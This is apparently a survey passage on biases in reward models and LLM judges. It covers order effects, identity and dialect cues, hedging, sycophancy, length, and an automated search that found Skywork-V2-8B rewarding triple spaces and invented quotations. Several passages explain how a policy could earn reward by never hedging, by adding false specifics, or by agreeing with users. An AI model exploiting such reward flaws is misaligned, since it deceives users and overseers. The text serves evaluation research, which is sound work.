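Order bias can exist without changing a judge's overall accuracy. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) swapped the answers in 500 pairs, and the accuracy of eight judges stayed about the same. If the better answer comes first about half the time, a judge that favors the first answer gains about as many correct verdicts as it loses. GPT-4o judged 66.5% of the swapped pairs correctly, but only 54.4% correctly in both orders. The problem gets worse with longer lists. When Ye and colleagues gave judges three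 or four answers, most judges kept the same choice less than half the time after the answers were reordered.

Order bias is nonetheless one of the easier biases to handle in training, because a policy that can learn to cite invented books still can't choose where its answer appears in the judge's prompt. Shuffling the order turns the bias into noise, and judging each pair in both orders shows which verdicts depend on the order.

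### Verdicts that change after any edit

If a judge changes its verdict after reading that an answer's author is black, the cause may be race, or any extra sentence might have had the same effect. To tell which, we need to compare the result with that of a harmless edit. JudgeBiasBench has no such control, but CALM has two tests that can serve as one. Ye and colleagues asked each judge the same question twice with nothing changed, and also tested a "distraction" cue, such as a remark that the author of one answer loves eating pasta. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed.

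| Judge | Nothing changed | Irrelevant remark | Identity of the author | Invented citation | Majority opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.4% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 33.8% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14.4% | 27.1% | 14.5% | 15.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 21.0% | 18.6% | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4 | 11.6% | 18.6% | 21.2% | 20.4% | 31.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.5% | 12.2% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 9.6% | 21.5% | 17.4% | 22.1% | 29.0% |

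For GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5, stating the author's identity changed hardly more verdicts than asking again. For four of the six judges, the irrelevant remark changed more verdicts than the identity did. Only the majority claim clearly changed more verdicts than the irrelevant remark, and only for four judges. For GPT-4o and ChatGPT, the two changed about as many. The identity, citation and majority columns use 150 pairs each, so differences of a few points mean little. Invented citations changed 21% of GPT-4o's verdicts, but the irrelevant remark, which was about pasta, did the same, so the citation result alone doesn't show that GPT-4o defers to authority.

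Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found much the same with Qwen3-4B, a small open model that can answer directly or reason first. Without reasoning, a control sentence about one assistant volunteering at an animal shelter changed 10.8% of verdicts. The majority claim changed 13.5%, a demographic label 12.2%, and a label such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert" 8.8%. With reasoning, all four fell to 6–8%. Reasoning seems to have made the judge steadier in general, with little sign of a special effect on prejudice or conformity. The control isn't entirely neutral, though, because it praises the volunteer's dedication and says the staff like him, which could make his answer more appealing.

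A similar control for JudgeBiasBench would be easy to build. Gemini could rewrite both answers without adding or removing any feature, and the effect of each bias could then be compared with the share of correct verdicts that this rewriting overturned. For the identity tests, the control could be a prefix such as "I am a morning person".

The cue may also change the quality of the answer. Yang and colleagues tested for a preference for long answers by cutting correct solutions to mathematics problems down to the final number and leaving the wrong ones with all their reasoning. The correct options averaged 2 tokens (word fragments) and the wrong ones 139. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the correct option only 22.6% of the time. Some of the errors must come from bias or weak arithmetic, but a bare number is also a worse answer for anyone who wants to see the working, and a judge that can't solve the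 problem has only the working to judge by.

### Gender and race

In JudgeBiasBench, identity prefixes reversed 15.2% to 35.2% of the reward models' correct verdicts for gender and 18.0% to 55.0% for race. The 55.0% came from a reward model in the Tulu 3 family, which initially judged about 249 of the 297 race pairs correctly but got about 137 of those wrong when the better answer had a prefix. The judges' rates were generally lower, at 8.9% to 27.8% for gender and 12.7% to 40.4% for race. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reward models pick up discriminatory associations.

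The test can't establish prejudice, because it compares an answer with a prefix to one without. "I am black" is an odd way for an assistant to begin an arithmetic answer, and a reward model might score any answer with such an odd opening lower. To show prejudice, the test would have to compare different identities on the same answer.

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, made that comparison. They trained reward models on several preference datasets and then tested them in two ways. For "auto-influence", both sides of a pair hold the same answer with different prefixes. An unbiased model should choose each prefix half the time, so the measure is

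win rate of the first prefix − 0.5

"Cross-influence" measures how much accuracy changes when the prefixes are added to a better and a worse answer.

One of these models was Llama 2 7B trained on comments from a legal advice forum on Reddit, where upvotes showed which comment people preferred. Given two copies of an answer, it chose the one beginning "I am a woman" over the one with no prefix 98.8% of the time, and over the one beginning "I am a man" about 90% of the time. It chose "I am black" over "I am white" about 79% of the time. Its accuracy without prefixes was 79%. Adding "I am a woman" to the worse answer lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, and adding it to the better answer raised accuracy by 9. On a forum about human resources, adding "I am a man" to the better answer and "I am a woman" to the worse one lowered accuracy to 47%, which is below chance.

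The win rates look more alarming than the changes in accuracy because even a tiny preference decides the outcome when the answers are otherwise identical. The reward models in this study also received both answers in one prompt, which makes a difference in prefixes easy to detect. A model that scores each answer alone might be less affected.

The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on the Reddit datasets preferred female prefixes to male ones, and tended to rank the racial prefixes black first, then Hispanic, then white, with no prefix last. Models trained on Anthropic's data, in which a language model wrote the answers, preferred no prefix to either gender prefix and tended to favor "I am white" over "I am black". Kumar and colleagues also tested the underlying language models before any reward training. Their preferences varied, but became much more alike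 after training on the same data, so the bias more likely comes from the data than from the underlying models. Good answers on an advice forum may often open with a personal statement such as "I am a lawyer", which could explain why the Reddit-trained models preferred any "I am" prefix to none, but not why they preferred female prefixes to male ones.

These results show that JudgeBiasBench can miss some biases. Its identity tests add the prefix only to the better answer, so a reward model that strongly favored "I am a woman" would become more accurate and appear to have no gender bias. The sentiment test adds emotion only to the worse answer. Ye and colleagues found that judges mostly choose against emotional answers, so for many judges that cue would make the right choice easier. Testing each cue on both answers in turn would reveal a bias in either direction.

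Kumar and colleagues reduced the effect by adding three copies of every training pair with randomly chosen prefixes and unchanged labels. Prefixes then had much less influence on accuracy, and accuracy without them hardly changed. Training with racial prefixes also somewhat reduced the effect of gendered ones, though less than training with gendered prefixes did.

### Dialect

People rarely state their race in a prompt, but the way they write may suggest it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers took 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench and used published rules to translate the prompts and both answers into African American Language. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

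Accuracy fell for every model, by 1 to 7 percentage points (4 on average), and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In the PIN example, one model scored a refusal higher in the original English but scored the answer "1234" higher after translation. Because both answers are in the same dialect, a simple penalty for the dialect would lower both scores and leave the choice unchanged. The drop in accuracy therefore suggests that the models are worse at distinguishing better answers from worse ones in this dialect. This is closer to error than to bias, but people who write in the dialect would still get less accurate grading.

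When Mire and colleagues compared each text with its machine translation into African American Language, all 17 models scored the mainstream English version higher. But on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models favored mainstream English, nine favored African American Language and two showed no clear preference. Those texts are mostly tweets, scored without a prompt, so they are an unusual input for a reward model. The machine translations may have lost points for their spelling, as the film reviews in the RATE experiment did for typos. Speakers of the dialect rated the translations' spelling rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, and one translated answer contains the word "uploat". Adding an equal number of misspellings unrelated to any dialect to the mainstream versions would show how much of the effect is due to spelling.

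All 17 models also preferred a mainstream English reply when the user wrote in African American Language. Whether this counts as a bias depends on what users want. In a study cited by Mire and colleagues, speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot less trustworthy when it used the dialect than when it used standard English. Mire and colleagues argue that those speakers should decide how a model replies.

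### A judge as the filter, and a cue that marks the loser

Gemini 2.5 Pro removed about a third of the pairs it checked for JudgeBiasBench. As intended, this removed pairs in which the rewrite had made the worse answer better. It probably also removed pairs in which the cue misled Gemini itself, which are the pairs the benchmark is meant to contain.

The identity sets give a rough idea of how often this happened, because a prefix leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. Gemini still rejected 35% of the gender pairs and 41% of the race pairs. Even without a cue, the strong judges Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini disagreed with human labels on 20% to 27% of pairs in the unfiltered sets. If Gemini disagrees about as often, the prefixes may have caused the remaining rejections. The benchmark would then understate any bias that a grader shares with Gemini.

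Filtering also leaves easier pairs. Without cues, Claude was right on 94.8% of the filtered gender pairs and 74.0% of the unfiltered bandwagon pairs. Cues probably overturn fewer verdicts when one answer is clearly better, so the rates for style and identity aren't directly comparable with those for context and order.

Zhou and colleagues had two doctoral students check 100 of the rewritten pairs that had passed the filter. The students found that 95% contained the intended cue and 97% kept the original order of quality. This is good evidence that most of the remaining style pairs work as intended, though the students saw the original human preference while judging, which may have swayed them. They didn't check the identity pairs or the pairs that Gemini had removed.

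Training on similar pairs reveals a different weakness. The researchers added wrong answers to a preference dataset, most of them written by GPT-4o to display one of the biases, and trained reward models to rank these below the preferred answer. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained only on the ordinary pairs was right on 79.8% of the JudgeBiasBench pairs without cues and 60.0% with them. With the extra answers, its accuracy was 77.2% without cues and 83.7% with them. A neutral grader shouldn't do better when the cues are misleading. The model probably learned to treat the cue as a sign of the worse answer, which it nearly always is in both the training data and the test.

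Park and colleagues' training data did less well on this benchmark than on their own test, EvalBiasBench. It raised one fine-tuned grader's score on EvalBiasBench from 66.3% to 85.0%, but here it lowered the Llama 3.1 reward model's bias sensitivity rate only from 31.2% to 27.7%. A fix can look much better on its designers' own test than on another.

Yang and colleagues trained models to detect when a judge's verdict was biased, then built two test sets with the cues reversed so that such a shortcut would fail. In one set the longer answer was always correct, and in the other the majority's choice was. A detector trained only on yes-or-no labels had done well on the original test, but its accuracy on the reversed length set was zero. Detectors also trained on written explanations still did well on both reversed sets.

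## Questions with checkable answers

When questions have known answers, researchers can probe a grader for bias without relying on raters' preferences. They can also check whether the grader can identify the right answer unaided, which helps to separate bias from error.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on four sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (57 academic subjects), BigBench (18 reasoning tasks) and PlausibleQA (factual questions, each with three plausible wrong answers). Most probes used test sets of 738 to 13,542 questions, so sampling error is much smaller than in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, which used 100 pairs per feature.

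Three of the reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and share a training recipe, so their results aren't independent. The fourth comes from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth, an older model built on DeBERTa, scored 26.4% on the general test of reward models introduced in *RewardBench 2* (2025), while the other four scored between 69.8% and 89.4%.

### Length

A small Llama model attempted each GSM8K problem 100 times. For each problem, the researchers took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average), then had the same model expand the correct one to about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one has been expanded.

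| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa performs at chance level when the two solutions have similar lengths, so its 83.7% is a weaker result than it looks. The four newer models have the opposite bias and often choose a wrong solution over a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and *Reward Bias Substitution* attributes the reversed bias to that curation. This is plausible, though the experiment doesn't compare models trained with and without the curation.

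The newer models don't seem to penalize length in general. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 ordinary answers to each GSM8K question, the correlation between score and length within a question was between −0.02 and +0.03 for these four models. On RewardBench 2, longer answers tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. The table's result is therefore better described as a penalty for padding a finished solution to nearly three times its length. Readers might dislike the padding too, but that wouldn't justify choosing a wrong solution.

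The probe also lacks RATE's control, because it rewrites only the correct solution to be longer. A small model may introduce mistakes as it expands a solution, and a grader would be right to mark those down. Expanding the incorrect solution as well would show how much of the drop is due to rewriting.

### Hedging and stated confidence

For the hedging probe, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". Write C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for the added uncertainty. They require a reward model that is capable of the task to give scores in this order:

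r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

A correct answer should score higher than an incorrect one, however either is worded. Hedging may lower the score of a correct answer, but it should never lower the score of an incorrect one.

All five models broke this ordering. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On GSM8K, Skywork-Llama chose a hedged correct answer over a blunt wrong one 26.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Given a blunt and a hedged version of the same wrong answer, the models usually chose the blunt one. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, which chose the hedged version 62.6% of the time.

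This preference hardly depended on whether the model could identify the right answer. On questions where Skywork-Llama ranked the correct answer first, it preferred the blunt version of that answer 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the question set. On questions where it ranked a wrong answer first, the figure was still 87% to 100%. A policy trained against this grader would earn more reward by never expressing doubt.

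The probe uses a single fixed sentence, and some of the penalty may come from putting any preamble before a short answer rather than from expressing doubt. The same may be true of the identity prefixes in JudgeBiasBench. Adding a neutral opening such as "Thanks for the question" would test whether a preamble alone lowers the score.

An answer can also state its confidence outright. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently favored the more confident copy, whether the answer was good or bad. The team then trained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Training a Llama policy with this model reduced the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on GSM8K by 6.44 points, and accuracy rose by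 2.73 points.

Fein and colleagues expressed confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" instead of as a number, because some reward models favored particular numbers. They attached each word to the correct answer and recorded which version scored highest. They calculated the rank correlation between that choice and whether the model had ranked the correct answer first without any confidence label. A reward model that scored the "high" version highest only when it had ranked the correct answer first would have a correlation near 1. The correlations were 0.00 for DeBERTa, 0.07 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI's model and 0.35 for Skywork-Llama.

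### The order of the options

The order of the options in a question can affect even a reward model that scores each answer separately. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and compared each model's accuracy. They summarize the deviations as 2% to 28%. In their detailed results, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranges from 0.8 percentage points for Skywork-Llama on MMLU to 27.7 for DeBERTa on GSM8K.

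The bias also appeared when the question listed the options in a sentence. In that format, Skywork-Llama's accuracy on GSM8K differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, but its accuracy on BigBench did not differ. DeBERTa favored the last option, while the other models generally favored the first.

If the reward favors the first option, a policy can learn to pick it even though the policy doesn't control the order. Shuffling the options turns a judge's order bias into noise, but it wouldn't remove this incentive, because the policy also sees the shuffled order.

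### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Agreement with a user is harmful only if the user is wrong. SycEval, a test of language models, therefore distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy, as Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. In regressive sycophancy, a model abandons a correct answer under pressure from the user. In progressive sycophancy, it changes a wrong answer to a correct one under such pressure, which isn't clearly a fault.

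Fein and colleagues adapted the distinction to reward models by adding "I think the answer is..." to the question, followed by either a correct or an incorrect suggestion. They kept only questions on which the reward model had ranked the correct answer first without a suggestion, because a model that didn't know the answer might reasonably defer to the user. Unlike SycEval, they counted any agreement with a correct user as progressive in their main results, even though the model already had the right answer.

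| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user (ideal: 0%) | Agrees with a right user (ideal: 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The last column can serve as a control. The model already ranked the correct answer first, so if it switches to another answer when the user endorses the correct one, the cause can't be deference. DeBERTa switched away from the correct answer about 40% of the time even when the user suggested it, so its 63.3% agreement with wrong users may largely reflect instability. AllenAI's model almost never did, which makes its 58.3% much stronger evidence of sycophancy.

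The filter can also let through lucky guesses. Suppose a reward model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. It will get 40% + 15% = 55% right, so 27% (15/55) of the questions that pass the filter will be guesses. Requiring the model to pick the correct answer with the options in several different orders would remove many of them.

Guessing might explain some of the differences between subjects. Skywork-Llama agreed with wrong users on 11.7% of the PlausibleQA questions that passed the filter but on 51.0% of those from GSM8K. The GSM8K answers in this probe contain no working, so the reward model has to solve the problem itself to check them.

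### Sensitivity to a model's writing style

The last probe tests for a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Unlike the others, it doesn't use known answers. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers that 24 language models had written to users' requests. Ten language models then calculated each answer's probability, adjusted for its length. The researchers subtracted the median of the other nine models' results from each model's result. The difference measures how much more typical an answer is of one model's writing than of the others'.

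They then correlated this measure with the reward models' scores. For each of the five reward models, the average absolute correlation across the ten writing styles was between 0.08 and 0.12. A correlation of about 0.1, squared, means that a typical style accounts for about 1% of the variation in how the reward models rank answers. The strongest correlation, 0.37, was between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores and the style of Qwen2.5-7B, and accounts for about 14% of the variation.

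These correlations don't show a simple preference for a reward model's own family. All five reward models gave higher scores to writing typical of Qwen2.5-7B, although none uses it as its base. Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores also correlated more strongly with the style of Llama 3.1 8B (0.17) than with that of its own base, Qwen3-8B (0.06). *RewardBench 2* did find a slight family preference using a different method, which compared how different reward models rank the same base model's answers.

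The larger problem is that the probe does not control for answer quality. Answers that resemble Qwen2.5-7B's writing may be better. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes similar difficulties in research on judges that prefer their own writing. It cites one finding that rewriting both answers in the same style reduces this preference by a third to a half, and another that, on checkable questions, strong judges' preference for their own answers is mostly justified because those answers are correct. Repeating the style probe on answers known to be correct would remove the most obvious difference in quality.

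### Removing a direction from the model

Fein and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models without retraining them. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, called activations, and its last layer turns these into a score. They computed the activation direction for length, p, by subtracting the average activations for short correct solutions from the average for long correct ones and scaling the result to unit norm.

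The repair then removes the part of each answer's activations that lies along p. If h is the original list of activations, the new one is

h_new = h − α(p · h)p

where α sets the strength of the removal, and α = 1 removes that part completely. For example, if h = (2, 1) and p = (0.6, 0.8), then p · h = 2 and h_new = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along p. To remove several directions, the researchers first made them perpendicular to one another, so that they would not remove any overlap twice.

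If the last layer is linear with weights w, the repair changes the score by −α(p · h)(w · p), so the score changes only if the last layer gives some weight to p. The repair is equivalent to editing the last layer's weights, much as *BiasReducer* does. It also discards any useful information along p.

The repair worked well against length bias on most models. AllenAI's accuracy gap between short and long solutions shrank from 25.0 to 6.4 points, and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 13.9 to 3.1. Skywork-Llama's shrank only from 7.5 to 5.5, which could be chance. DeBERTa's gap almost disappeared, but its accuracy ended up near 46% on both kinds of solution, so the repair removed the bias without giving the model any ability to judge the mathematics.

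Removing the hedging direction cut the average accuracy penalty from 22.6 points to almost zero. It also made the preference for blunt answers more sensible. Afterward, Skywork-Llama preferred the blunt version of a correct answer 59% to 74% of the time when it could identify that answer, and 23% to 51% when it couldn't.

Results for the other two repairs were mixed. With α = 1, removing the directions for stated confidence raised Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered Skywork-Llama's from 0.35 to 0.13. With α = 0.5, Skywork-Llama's correlation stayed at 0.35. The right strength therefore depends on the model, and finding it requires labeled questions. The repair for the order of multiple-choice options on GSM8K reduced DeBERTa's deviation from 27.7 to 4.3 points but hardly changed Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's.

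The method failed for sycophancy. On BigBench, removing the agreement direction lowered Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong users from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model had been wrong and the user was right, it also accepted the correction less often, with the rate falling from 57.0% to 16.8%. On GSM8K, AllenAI's model got worse on both measures. Its agreement with wrong users rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and its acceptance of valid corrections fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

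The direction separates answers that agree with the user from answers that don't, whether or not the user is right. To remove only harmful agreement, the repair would need a direction that separates it from other agreement. The researchers looked for one by training a simple classifier on the activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored only 0.49 to 0.77 at telling regressive (harmful) from progressive agreement, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 at telling long solutions from short ones.

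Papadatos and Freedman had reported more success in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They penalized signs of sycophancy inside a reward model, and policies optimized against the new reward became less sycophantic. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the later failure, because a policy that agreed less with everyone would also look less sycophantic. Detecting that would require testing whether the policy also agreed less with users who were correct.

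Fein and colleagues classify length, hedging and order as low-complexity biases, which one or a few directions can largely capture. They classify sycophancy and writing style as high-complexity, but their evidence is weaker for style than for sycophancy. After they removed one direction, the classifier's score for style fell to about 0.54 in four of the five models, roughly as low as it fell for order.

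### Checking for side effects

A repair could remove a bias and still make the reward model worse overall. *SteerRM* (2026) warns that directly suppressing activations harms performance because different kinds of information overlap in them. It instead suppresses features found with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into more separate parts. This raised accuracy on the hard questions of another benchmark, RM-Bench, by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models.

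The simpler repair lowered accuracy only slightly on RewardBench 2. The average fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when Fein and colleagues removed the length, hedging, order and confidence directions together. They count a repair as harmless if they can rule out a loss of five points or more. That margin is generous, since about five points separated the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The largest losses from a single repair were about two points, for DeBERTa and AllenAI's model.

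Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. For one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction shrank the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2 points, although ranking accuracy barely changed. GRPO would cancel a uniform change of scale when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Methods that balance the raw score against a penalty for drifting from the original policy would need retuning.

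The researchers also tested the length repair in best-of-N sampling, with 64 answers per question from a small Llama model. On GSM8K, the share of selected answers that were correct, averaged across the five reward models, rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four averaged 69.4% both before and after. This is expected, since their scores had almost no correlation with length on these answers before the repair.

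For AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the researchers built new length directions from the longest and shortest answers to 293 separate prompts. The average size of the correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In a length-adjusted comparison, the repaired models' selections beat the originals' for four of the five reward models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. AllenAI's model got worse, with a win rate of 46.2%. *Reward Bias Substitution*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, also finds a benefit on four of the five models.

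An earlier method of correcting length bias estimated the relationship between score and length across all prompts together and subtracted it. This reduced the overall correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average size of the correlation within a prompt was 0.12, slightly higher than with no correction. The correction wouldn't have helped with best-of-N sampling, where the correlation within a prompt matters because the method only compares answers to the same prompt.

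### From short answers to open-ended ones

Most answers in this battery are a single short sentence, whereas reward models usually score paragraphs. The length results show that a bias can reverse when the kind of answer changes. Repairs also may not carry over. The repair based on the GSM8K length direction slightly strengthened the existing preference for longer answers in AllenAI's model on RewardBench 2, raising the correlation between length and score from 0.37 to 0.44. If the aim is to make the score independent of length, that correlation should fall toward zero.

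Somewhat better evidence suggests that the hedging repair affects more than the one sentence used to build it. Fein and colleagues found 257 cases on RewardBench 2 in which removing the hedging direction changed a reward model's choice. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing which one the repaired model had chosen. The newly chosen answers averaged 3.29 and the original choices 2.40. These ratings don't show whether the added uncertainty was justified.

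Two kinds of factual question can give different results. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, adding a length penalty during training lowered a policy's accuracy on TriviaQA, where the policy writes its own answers, from 56% to 41%, but didn't change its accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

Results on sycophancy may carry over least from questions with checkable answers to other questions. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested language models for three kinds of sycophancy at successive stages of training. After Tülu 3 8B learned to imitate sample answers, further training lowered its regressive sycophancy on factual questions from 50.9% to 45.7% but raised its agreement with users' opinions from 84.8% to 93.5%. Its score for social sycophancy, which includes validating users and accepting their assumptions, stayed near 74%. These results are for policies rather than graders, but they show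 that one kind of sycophancy can fall while another rises. In reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found no excess preference for agreement on opinion questions.

Some open-ended claims deserve correction even though they have no answer key. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) extend the distinction between good and bad agreement to such claims. They had a language model label each claim as, for example, valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify, and they counted agreement as sycophancy only if the claim called for correction or qualification.

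They then examined three collections of human preferences. For each, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

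All three collections favored agreement with valid factual claims. A reward model could therefore learn to reward agreement in general, which might be one reason Fein and colleagues couldn't separate harmful from helpful agreement. The collections differed on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Chatbot Arena's users often chose the more agreeable answer, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. A grader's measured sycophancy on such claims would therefore depend on which people set the standard.

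Labeling the claims' validity avoids relying on those preferences, but it replaces the answer key with a judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that their judge matched human labels on about 92% of 398 examples. If the judge's mistakes on the other 8% favored agreement, they would hide the bias the test is meant to measure.

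## Searching for biases that nobody has listed

A fixed battery finds only the biases that its designers thought to test. JudgeBiasBench and the battery by Fein and colleagues both included Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model built on Llama 3.1, but neither tested how it responds to extra spaces between words. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that the model often scores an answer higher when three spaces separate the words instead of one. The idea to test spacing came from an automated search, in which language models propose features, edit answers and judge the results.

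### How the search works

The search looks for features that raise the reward model's score but that a judge dislikes. For a feature A, Wang and colleagues define

R(A) = average of (score of the answer with A − score of the answer without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with A, counting ties as half

A is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stands in for human raters, who would cost too much to consult on thousands of candidates.

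A reward model may favor a feature in some kinds of answer and not in others, so the search runs separately on 20 topics, such as Python debugging and conspiracy theories. The researchers wrote the list of topics, and language models generated users' prompts for each one. The search on a topic has six steps:

1. Six open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
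2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt and proposes features that might explain the scores. The scores it sees are reversed, and its instructions ask for features of low-scoring answers, which steers it toward flaws that the reward model likes. The instructions don't mention reward model bias, because that might prompt it to repeat well-known examples.
3. A language model groups similar proposals, leaving 64 candidates.
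4. GPT-5 mini adds each candidate feature to a sample of answers, changing as little else as possible. The reward model and the judge then compare the edited answers with the originals.
5. The search drops the candidates with the lowest R(A) and those with the highest J(A). From the rest it keeps 16, starting with those that no other candidate beats on both measures.
6. A language model reads the history of each survivor and writes four variations of it. The search then returns to step 4.

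Ten candidates per topic remain after the last round. The researchers retest these on new prompts, with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast each making the edits. They correct for the number of candidates tested, then remove duplicates and any features that people wouldn't mind.

### What it found in Skywork-V2-8B

The search considered about 6,400 candidate features, 320 for each of 20 topics. Seventeen, from 7 of the topics, reached a final test on unseen prompts. A feature passed if it significantly raised the reward model's score with at least two of the three editing models and the judge significantly disfavored it with at least two. Ten features passed. The table shows seven of the seventeen, with R(A) followed by J(A) for each editing model.

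| Feature added | Topic | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.27, 2% | +1.20, 2% | +1.00, 2% | Yes |
| Uncited quotation from a named official | Made-up events | +1.29, 18% | +1.24, 14% | +1.10, 8% | Yes |
| Claim to learn continuously from interactions | AI consciousness | +0.84, 12% | +0.95, 11% | +0.57, 12% | Yes |
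| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.80, 21% | +3.20, 26% | +2.46, 17% | Yes |
| Mistakes that lead to getting caught | Unethical behavior | +1.87, 23% | +1.57, 57% | +0.12, 21% | Yes |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | +0.96, 50% | +0.93, 50% | +0.88, 50% | No |
| Long bullets instead of short, punchy lines | TikTok ideas | +6.37, 33% | +0.27, 18% | +0.99, 27% | No |

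By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1.2 points means the reward model gives the answer with triple spaces a 77% chance of being preferred. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred that answer in 2% of pairs.

The effect of triple spaces depends heavily on the topic. They raised the average score by 2.37 points in answers about conspiracy theories but lowered it by 3.68 in workplace emails. Across all 20 topics the effects average +0.07, so a battery that pooled the topics would probably not have detected an effect. Similarly, adding a list changed the average score by just 0.02 on 512 prompts of many kinds but raised it by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides.

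In one example of an invented quotation, the prompt asked about a correction in a newspaper, and the original answer said that it couldn't provide that information. The edited answer added a denial from an editor-in-chief called Jane Doe. Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was a special case, so they wrote a more general feature by hand: specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points, although the judge preferred the version with them only 15.6% of the time. This fits Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models favor blunt wrong answers over hedged ones.

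### Refining candidates and finding planted biases

The triple-space feature emerged over several rounds. One sampled answer contained a typo, which led to the candidate "contains minor spelling or typographical errors". Such errors lowered the reward model's score by 0.40, but the judge preferred answers with them only 6% of the time, which is presumably why the search kept the candidate. Later rounds developed it into repeated words (−0.76), extra spacing (+0.91) and finally triple spaces (+0.41 at that stage). A search that tested only the first proposals would have rejected the typo candidate and so would not have found triple spaces.

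To test whether refinement helps in general, Wang and colleagues compared three searches with the same budget. The deepest started with 64 candidates and added four rounds of 16 × 4 variations, for a total of 320. Another used fewer rounds with more variations in each. The flat search, a form of best-of-N, generated four variations of each of the 64 initial candidates before any were tested, also 320 in total. The deepest search found the strongest and most varied biases, and the flat search did worst. But the researchers ran each search only once, and only six topics produced any validated biases, so the evidence is only suggestive.

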